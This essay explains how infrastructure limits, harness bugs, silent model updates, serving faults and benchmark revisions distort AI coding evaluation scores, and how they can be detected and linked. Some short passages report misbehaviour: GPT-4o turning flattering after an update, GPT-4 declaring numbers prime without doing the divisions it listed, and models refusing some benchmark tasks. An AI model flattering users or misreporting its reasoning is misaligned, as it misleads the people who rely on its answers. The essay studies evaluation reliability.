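Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes what happened when the machines running a benchmark changed. The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives an agent a command line and 89 tasks, such as building software from source or training a model. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors.

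The cause was the way the cluster enforced memory limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with a reserved amount of memory and a ceiling above which the system kills it. Terminal-Bench recommended one figure per task, and Anthropic's cluster used it for both settings, so even a brief spike above that figure could get the container killed. Such spikes are frequent in agents' memory use. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured a baseline of about 185 MB for the agent software, with jumps of up to 2.9 GB within one second, nearly all of them during tool calls. A container can stay far below its limit for most of a run and still be killed while the agent installs a library. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended figure.

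Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Less than 2 points higher, within noise |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

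Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. The score barely moved because most of the runs that would have crashed failed anyway. With memory above three times the recommended amount, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of that gain, even if every run that avoided a crash had succeeded. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites.

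In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents start by installing the usual Python data science libraries, and under a strict memory limit they run out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. A strict limit therefore favors agents that use little memory, while a generous one makes the task easier for agents that rely on large tools. Either limit can make a reasonable test, but scores obtained under different limits shouldn't be plotted as a single series.

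The six-point gap is between two extremes, and Anthropic rigorously tested only its own models. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect across 13 models from four companies when both the memory and time limits were removed. Scores rose by an average of 5.6 points, ranging from 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by almost 3 points with the limits and trailed it by about 2 without them. These leads are within the margin of error, though, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two limits.

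The effect is smaller where tasks need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, the score rose only 1.54 points when Anthropic provided five times the memory. Anthropic recommends setting separate values for the reserved amount and the ceiling, close enough that scores at the two differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that meant a ceiling of about three times the recommended amount, though the benchmark's maintainers have since recalibrated its resources. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until evaluators document and match their setups.

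### A nine-point gain from a harness defect

Bugs in the harness can also favor one model over another. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts an example from a talk by Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. When Buleandra tested an AI data analyst, a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points, which looked like a real gain in capability worth reporting to the company's researchers.

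Before sending the result, Buleandra read the transcripts. The newer model often added a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps how many rows a query returns. This is generally a sensible habit, but here it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

Arize does not say what the defect was or how many points remained. The harness may have mishandled large results, causing the older model to fail on correct queries. A significance test would not have found the problem, because the newer model did score higher in that harness and would probably have done so on every repeat.

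### Why more repeats do not remove a resource difference

The difference between two scores is the sum of the change in the model, the effect of any change in the setup, and chance error. If each system attempts the suite K times and σ is the standard deviation of the score across repeats, the chance error has a standard deviation of σ√(2/K). The other two terms do not depend on K.

Suppose a team tests the same model on two clusters, one with strict memory limits and one with none, and the model scores six points higher on the second. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points with one run on each cluster, and the team may dismiss the gap as noise. With ten runs on each, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and with 100 it falls to 0.4. The gap is still about six points, but it now looks far too large to be noise. A team that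 doesn't know about the memory limits will become more confident in the false conclusion that the model improved.

Repeated runs can average out a condition only if it varies from run to run. Spreading runs over several days, as Anthropic suggests, helps average out slow responses at busy hours, but not the effect of a memory limit that stays the same all week.

Running both models under the same limits removes the score difference caused by a change in limits. If the old machines are gone but the team still has their settings, it can recreate the old limits and run one unchanged model under both setups to measure the gap. As with a change of suite, the team can't simply subtract that gap from other models' scores, because the limits affect each model's score by a different amount.

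## A hosted model that changes under a fixed name: ChatGPT in 2023 and later cases

A team can fix its own memory limits, but it usually rents the model from a company that can change the model without renaming it. In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse in this way. OpenAI denied it. Then Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy on one simple task had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months.

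OpenAI offered March and June 2023 snapshots of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 through its API (the interface through which other software calls a model). Chen and colleagues gave all four snapshots the same questions. One task was to say whether a number such as 17077 is prime, with an instruction to think step by step. This task produced the well-known fall in GPT-4's accuracy, while GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Another task was to solve 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The site accepted 52% of the March GPT-4's answers exactly as written and 10% of the June version's.

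The differences were too large to be run-to-run variation. On a survey of opinion questions, two runs of the March GPT-3.5 differed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, while the March and June versions differed on 27%.

### A test with only one right answer

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the prime test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. If a fraction q of the numbers are prime, a model that always answers "prime" scores q and one that always answers "not prime" scores 1 − q. With q = 1, switching from the first answer to the second moves the score from 100% to 0%, even if neither version can tell primes from composites.

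They tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March GPT-4 labeled almost all of them prime, and the June GPT-4 labeled almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most of its apparent reasoning, the March GPT-4 listed the primes it needed to divide by, then answered that the number was prime without doing any of the divisions.

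Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behavior. Capabilities come mainly from pre-training, which takes months and which the company does not repeat. Fine-tuning costs less, happens more often, and affects which capabilities a given prompt brings out. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability.

The code result had a similar problem. The June GPT-4 put marks around its code that make a chat window display it neatly, and LeetCode rejects a submission that contains them. (Narayanan and Kapoor also complained that the study never checked whether the code was correct. This isn't quite right, since LeetCode does run tests, but the marks meant that correct programs failed anyway.)

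### The revised figures

Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the prime test, added several tasks, and graded the code again after removing the extra text. The table gives GPT-4's scores.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites (final version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code, as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
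| Questions that need several Wikipedia lookups | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The fall on primes shrinks from 95 points to 33. If the answers on the original primes stayed the same, the March version must have classified about 70% of the new composites correctly, much better than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test. This is probably because their test excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while the new set included them, and a model can easily identify an even number as composite. The June version's 51.1% is about what a model would score by always answering "not prime".

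The June version did get worse at following this prompt. It mostly did not think step by step as instructed, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to 4. The same thing happened when Chen and colleagues asked the models to count "happy numbers", which are defined by a simple repeated calculation on a number's digits. Without the step-by-step instruction, the June version scored slightly higher than the March version, 32.0% against 27.0%. Adding the instruction raised the March version to 83.6% but the June version only to 35.2%.

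For code, the correction turns a fall into a rise, from 52% to 70%. That is a change from 26 to 35 problems out of 50, about the edge of what chance could produce, so I wouldn't make much of it. The fall from 26 to 5 on unedited answers is far larger than chance would produce, and it mattered to anyone whose software passed the code straight to another program. Formatting could also lower the older version's score. The agent software that performed the Wikipedia lookups expected replies in a set format, which the March GPT-4 often failed to follow even after finding the answer.

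The study still shows that an update can break prompts and software that worked with the previous version. It does not establish a general decline, and James Zou, one of its authors, told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall. It also compared two snapshots with different dates, so it does not show that a snapshot changes after its release. The people at risk were those who used the model under its undated name.

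### Faults in the serving system

In April 2025, ChatGPT's GPT-4o suddenly became flattering and agreeable after a training update. OpenAI said the update gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the label stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

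A model can also get worse when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 with 0.8% of requests. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
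- A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A compiler bug, also on TPUs, sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the cause.

Anthropic gives no share of traffic for the two TPU bugs. It says that about 30% of users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The rate of this routing error also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Evaluators using different platforms could therefore have tested "Sonnet 4" in the same week and measured differently affected systems.

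Users noticed the problems before they showed up in evaluations. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hides the damage. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The routing error was probably hard to detect from scores. Suppose an affected run passes 60% of tasks and a normal run passes 80%. If 0.8% of runs are affected, the score falls by 0.16 points. Even if 16% are affected, it falls by only 3.2 points, which running most suites once could not distinguish from chance. Anthropic has since built evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

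Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API. The scaffold had changed, so a team testing the same model through the API would not have detected the problem.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits had made the program look frozen. On March 26, it shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had undone all three changes by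 April 20.

Anthropic doesn't give an overall share of traffic, but says each change affected a different part of it. The evaluations failed for a different reason in each case. Internal tests showed slightly lower performance at medium effort, but Anthropic judged the loss worth the speed. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, while automated evaluations normally start fresh and run without a pause. The word limits passed several weeks of testing, but during the investigation Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

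Complaints alone are still weak evidence. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that people grow harder to satisfy even when a model stays the same. But in both of these incidents, users were right about problems that the evaluations missed.

### Testing an endpoint from outside

An endpoint is the address at which a provider serves a model. The obvious way to check whether that model has changed is to send the endpoint the same benchmark questions on a schedule. This measures something people care about, but it gets expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

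If the aim is only to detect a change, the tester doesn't need right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The tester collects completions of the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the endpoint. The reference can be a local copy of published weights, or the same endpoint at an earlier date, which is the only option for a closed model. The similarity k of two completions is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is

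D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are completions from the reference and q and q′ are completions from the endpoint, all for the same prompt. If completions agree at 20 positions on average within each source but at only 17 across sources, D = 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. For identical sources the expected distance is zero. To find out how large D gets by chance, the tester shuffles the completions between the two groups many times and recomputes it.

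In simulations with ten completions for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. It was much weaker when the weights had only been rounded to 16 bits. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. But a flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

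*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) has less encouraging results. The test's power stayed below 20% against coarsely rounded versions of smaller models, and different serving software could produce a large distance between two copies of the same model. Such a distance is a false alarm for someone who suspects a provider of swapping the model, but it may be a useful warning for someone tracking scores.

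*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a more sensitive signal. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token back, and records these values. Because they vary between identical requests, the tester averages each token's values over repeated requests. To compare two sets of requests, the tester takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then averages those differences. Shuffling again shows how large the result would be by chance.

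To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five small open models. In the table, AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Prompts | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 text prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
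| Probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for the benchmark and probability tracking overlap, so the clear advantage of probability tracking is its lower price. Chauvin and colleagues could afford to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, where users might expect the most stability. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the 37 changes. Two of the four providers they asked did not reply, and the other two would not give details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

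Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break the tie. If the model's internal scores for two tied tokens move apart by 0.02, the favored token's share rises from 50% to 50.5% at temperature 1, but to 88% at temperature 0.01. Testers can detect this shift by counting how often each token appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses output text alone, and its developers tried it on 131 endpoints. But each endpoint needs its own border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead proposes a fixed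 set of ordinary prompts, which testers can keep using after a change and across models.

All these methods can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether scores will move. It makes sense to use them as a cheap check and rerun the full suite when they detect a change. They are also poor at detecting faults that affect few requests. With one probe an hour and 0.8% of requests going to the wrong server, there is only an 18% chance that a day's 24 probes include a bad response. A provider that recognized the probes could also answer them from the old model.

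### What a pinned snapshot guarantees

Pinning means requesting a dated snapshot instead of the general name. It protects against the kind of change seen in the ChatGPT study, where the general name switches to a newer version. It also comes with a promise about the weights. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic, for example, has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. The same post reports that Opus 4.1 got worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025 after an upgrade to the serving software. A score from those hours would have been a poor baseline even though Anthropic had kept its promise.

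Ristea and Mavroudis measured how much the configuration behind a pinned model name varies. OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that handled a request. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names. The four names that were dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of a snapshot's responses.

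A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the outputs changed, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had 129 fingerprints in that study, yet Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in its probabilities between June and December 2025. The periods differ, so the findings don't directly contradict each other, but I suspect most of the fingerprints reflect harmless differences between servers. OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field, and its newer API leaves it out.

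Ristea and Mavroudis would like providers to run models on secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings. Anyone who trusts the hardware and its setup could then tell whether the model had changed, but this needs the provider's cooperation and infrastructure that doesn't yet exist at commercial scale.

Snapshots also expire, so a team that needs a stable reference for years may do better to download an open model and keep the weights, serving software and hardware fixed. For a hosted model, the team can run the probes on the day of every important score and store the responses with the score, because it can't collect March's probabilities in June.

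## Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 4.0: repairing a test and linking old scores to new

Faulty tasks can make scores wrong even when the model and the machines stay the same. A suite's maintainers must then either leave the faults in or repair them and make new scores no longer comparable with old ones. Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark that Anthropic used in its memory experiment, went through five versions in about a year, and its maintainers published enough data to show how several of the changes affected scores.

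| Version | Date | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 revised, new time and memory limits |
| 4.1 | November 2026 | 66 | Fixes to the grading code |

Most of these dates come from *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark. Snorkel counts 20 revised tasks in 4.0, while the maintainers count 19. The version numbers are a little misleading because 3.0 is a new set of tasks rather than a subset of the old 89, whereas 2.1 repairs 2.0 and 4.0 removes tasks from 3.0.

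### Auditing 89 tasks

A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container with software and files, a reference solution, tests that grade the result, and limits on time, processors and memory. Any of these can be faulty. People and language models reviewed the 2.0 tasks before release and tried to cheat on them, yet within months users had more than 50 open reports of defects. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe how they audited the whole suite with three agents:

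1. An evidence agent collects the task's files, transcripts from the public leaderboard and users' reports, without judging them.
2. An auditor compares this evidence with a rubric, labels the defect, cites its location and drafts a repair.
3. A verifier runs the reference solution, challenges the label and checks that the repair addresses the cause. (Some repairs that users had proposed only loosened a text pattern until one rejected answer passed.)

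A human maintainer then accepts or rejects the repair, since the agents can't change the benchmark themselves. The audit ended with 28 tasks to repair, some of which had more than one kind of defect:

- In 16 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. In query-optimize, for example, the tests required the agent to leave a database file identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this.
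- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since release, such as a software package or a website. Buchanan and colleagues call this task drift.
- In 8 tasks, the environment was at fault, usually because it had too little memory, disk space or time for a correct solution to run reliably.

The labels involve some judgment. The release notes for 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list nine cases of drift instead of 12. They also describe a different defect in query-optimize, whose tests required one dialect of the query language SQL while the instruction specified another.

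To see whether the labels depended on the auditor, Buchanan and colleagues had both Claude Code and Codex label all 89 tasks. The two agreed with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Cheaper models agreed fairly well on which tasks were faulty (0.55 to 0.77) but poorly on which ones had drifted (0.21 to 0.41). The team therefore relies on rerunning the reference solution to find drift. This works if the outside change breaks that solution, but it would miss a broken package that only other approaches use. A single clean run can also miss failures that appear when reference solutions are run in parallel or back to back, so one of the benchmark's reviewers ran them both ways, according to Snorkel AI.

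Two auditors can agree and both be wrong. The pipeline had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% when measured against the final list of repairs. These figures are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 that the maintainers repaired. They probably overstate the pipeline's accuracy, because it helped to produce that list. A better test used 34 tasks from another benchmark, Harbor-Index, all of which people also reviewed by hand. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the pipeline's 14 flags but also found defects it had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers.

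*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate auditor that, without access to the fixes, found 14 of 21 issues that the Terminal-Bench maintainers had fixed. It also reported major defects in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of those reports must be false alarms, but Terminal-Bench doesn't look unusually bad by comparison.

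### What the repairs did to the scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, on both 2.0 and 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, but the typical gain was much smaller. Averaged over all agents, the pass rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose from 35% to 48%, which adds 4.2 points to a score on 89 tasks. Just five tasks supplied 3.4 of those points:

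| Task | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |

In all five, the instruction and tests didn't match, and the tests had often rejected agents' valid solutions. In overfull-hbox, the tests instead accepted wrong answers, because a broken build left them with no correct answer to compare against. Repairing the task lowered its pass rate from 53.3% to 36.7%. Nine other repaired tasks also had lower pass rates in 2.1, but each fell by less than seven points, so many of these falls could be due to chance.

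The two weakest agents, which scored below 40% on 2.0, lost accuracy on 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and making a hard task solvable does little to help an agent that would have failed it anyway.

The ranking of the agents changed little. Its stability can be measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which for n agents without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

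where d is the number of places an agent moves. With 19 agents, the reported ρ of 0.958 means that the squares add up to about 48, as they would if 12 agents each moved two places. No agent moved more than three. This is reassuring for the broad order, but less so for anyone choosing between two neighbors on the leaderboard. A high correlation was also likely from the start, because the two versions share 61 unchanged tasks and the agents differed widely in ability.

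A repair can also change how hard a task is. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had earlier published its own corrected copy of the benchmark. When a task's instruction didn't match its tests, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to state what the tests checked. The 2.1 maintainers more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because an instruction that spells out the grading criteria gives the agent part of the answer. The same agent could therefore score differently on the two repaired versions.

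The repairs also don't settle how much time an agent should get. On 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own plain scaffold. When Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. The gaps under the standard limit had mostly reflected how fast each scaffold worked.

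### How removing tasks moves a score

Some invented results show how much a new version can change a score when the model stays the same.

| Change to the suite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs turn eight failures into passes | 50/89 = 56.2% | 58/89 = 65.2% |
| Maintainers remove eight tasks that the model passed | 50/74 = 67.6% | 42/66 = 63.6% |
| Maintainers remove eight tasks that the model failed | 50/74 = 67.6% | 50/66 = 75.8% |

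In general, removing r tasks from a suite of n changes a score S by

r(S − q) / (n − r)

where q is the model's pass rate on the removed tasks. So the score falls if the model did better on those tasks than on the suite as a whole, and rises if it did worse.

The release notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0 give several reasons for removing the eight tasks. Two were saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation solved them in all five runs. Models refused to do another two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

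Version 4.0 also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit and reset the processor and memory limits using Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample headroom before choosing a limit. Several models have scores from before and after this change. The 2.1 and 3.0 scores are from the Terminal-Bench announcement of 3.0, and the 4.0 scores are from Snorkel AI.

| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
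| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Fable 5 gained almost 11 points from 3.0 to 4.0. It had been passing about 25 of the 74 tasks, so even if it had always failed the eight that were removed, removing them would have raised its score only to 25/66, or 38%. The other six or seven points must have come from the revised tasks, the new limits, different settings or chance. For Sonnet 5, removal alone could explain about half of the fall. If it always passed the two saturated tasks and never passed the other six, its score would have dropped from 14.6% to 13.3%. Grok 4.5's scores are weak evidence of the new suite's effect because its scaffold also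 changed, from Cursor's to its own developer's.

### Version numbers that show which runs to repeat

Since 4.0, the benchmark's version number has indicated what an evaluator has to do with old results. It has the form x.y.z:

- a change in x, such as a new prompt, tool or memory limit, means running the agents again;
- a change in y, such as a correction to the tests, means regrading the stored files;
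- a change in z, such as new documentation, means that the old results still count.

Each task has its own version too. According to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, the software compares the stored runs with the new version of the suite and reruns or regrades only the tasks that need it. Regrading is possible because 3.0 moved the tests into a separate container. When a run ends, the harness saves the agent's files and passes them to that container, so it can run corrected tests on the same files later. Snorkel AI says 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks and fixes the tests, which is the kind of change regrading is meant for.

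The system saves money and reduces noise. If an old and a new score share the same stored runs on 50 tasks, chance on those tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. But someone has to decide which number to change, and they can get it wrong. For example, the rules put "pinning moving dependencies" in the last category because it shouldn't affect scores. If the dependency had already moved and some agents relied on it, the old runs were on a slightly different task.

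### Linking through shared models and shared tasks

The cleanest solution is to get scores for old models on the new suite by regrading and rerunning. This isn't always possible, because providers retire models and a full run can cost thousands of dollars. The alternative is to link the two versions through what they have in common.

One way to link old scores to new is to run a few models on both versions and use their results to convert the other models' scores. Adding a constant doesn't work because, as the table above shows, scores fell by different amounts. Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on 3.0 than on 2.1, and Luna scored 61 points lower. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7 because 2.1 had become too easy to separate strong models. By September 2026, the top five entries on Harbor's leaderboard for 2.1 were between 85.8% and 87.4%.

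Another method is to compare only the unchanged tasks. Take the invented model that went from 50 to 58 passes out of 89, and suppose that its passes broke down like this:

| Tasks | 2.0 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 61 unchanged | 41 | 41 |
| 28 repaired | 9 | 17 |
| All 89 | 50 | 58 |

On the unchanged tasks the model scores 67% both times, so the whole gain comes from the repairs. This comparison needs only the results for each task, which many leaderboards don't publish. It is also less precise, because an error bar based on 61 tasks is about 20% wider than one based on 89. The 61 tasks are also easier than the full suite, because the repaired ones were mostly hard, so a model that has improved mainly on hard tasks will appear to have improved less than it did.

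Terminal-Bench 4.0 also changed the time and memory limits for some 47 tasks while keeping their instructions and tests from 3.0. An evaluator who treated these tasks as unchanged would credit the model with any passes that came from the extra time.

### The reading scores of 1986

American school testing had this problem in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests samples of pupils across the United States to track whether they are learning more or less than earlier pupils. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell sharply among 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Two years is a very short time for children across a country to become so much worse at reading, and the scores of 13-year-olds had barely moved.

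Analysts linked the two years through reading questions that both assessments had used. But the test booklets had changed, so the shared questions appeared in a different order, next to different material and with different timing. The analysts had treated each question as the same measure wherever it appeared, although a pupil may well answer it differently at the end of a long booklet than at the start.

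To find out how much this mattered, in 1988 the assessment's organizers gave some pupils the 1984 booklets and a comparable random group the 1986 booklets. Because both groups took the tests in the same year, a real change in reading ability could not cause a difference between them. Beaton and Zwick concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990) that the booklet changes explained much of the apparent decline. Beaton's maxim about not changing the measure comes from this episode.

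AI evaluators can run the experiment more directly, because a model, unlike a pupil, doesn't remember taking the test before. They can run the same model snapshot on the 47 tasks under the old limits and again under the new ones, then compare the results task by task.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, or IRT, is the usual statistical method for comparing pupils who took different tests. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a slope a, and it assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

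P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The slope determines how fast that chance rises as ability increases. Questions that appear in both tests, or people who take both, put the two tests on one scale. Someone who took only one test can then be compared with everyone else.

The same formula can be applied to whole benchmarks, with a model's score in place of P. The Terminal-Bench results make a small example. Ability has no natural unit, so set the difficulty of version 2.1 to 0 and its slope to 1. A model's ability is then ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is its score on 2.1. This gives 1.64 for Fable 5 and 1.32 for Opus 4.8. Their scores on 3.0, 33.8% and 21.1%, give two equations for that version's slope and difficulty:

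a(1.64 − b) = −0.67

a(1.32 − b) = −1.32

The solution, before rounding, is a slope of about 2.0 and a difficulty of about 1.98. The formula can now predict the other four models' scores on 3.0 from their scores on 2.1 alone.

| Model | Score on 2.1 | Predicted on 3.0 | Actual on 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 16% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14% | 14.6% |
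| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 22% | 17.8% |

Except for Grok 4.5, the fit is surprisingly good for a link based on two models, but part of that is luck. The scores on 2.1 have margins of error of two to three points, and if the true gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 2.1 were half as large, the slope for 3.0 would be about twice as steep. A real link should use all the shared models at once. The formula is also unsafe to use far outside the range of these models' scores. For example, it predicts less than 1% on 3.0 for a model that scored 40% on 2.1, but none of these models scored anywhere near 40%.

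IRT assumes that a single ability explains performance on all the tasks, and that once this ability is known, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another. Ten versions of the same refund request would violate the second assumption. IRT also assumes that a shared task has the same difficulty and slope in both tests, which was not true of the 1986 booklets. Contamination can violate this assumption too. If solutions to the shared tasks leak into training data, newer models pass those tasks more often, so the fit overestimates their ability and makes the new tasks look harder than they are.

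### One scale for 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends the method to AI benchmarks in general. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale that combines 41 benchmarks to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They fitted the same formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, estimating one capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power, so an upward trend in capability over time isn't built in.

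Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty more sharply but becomes useless sooner above and below that level.

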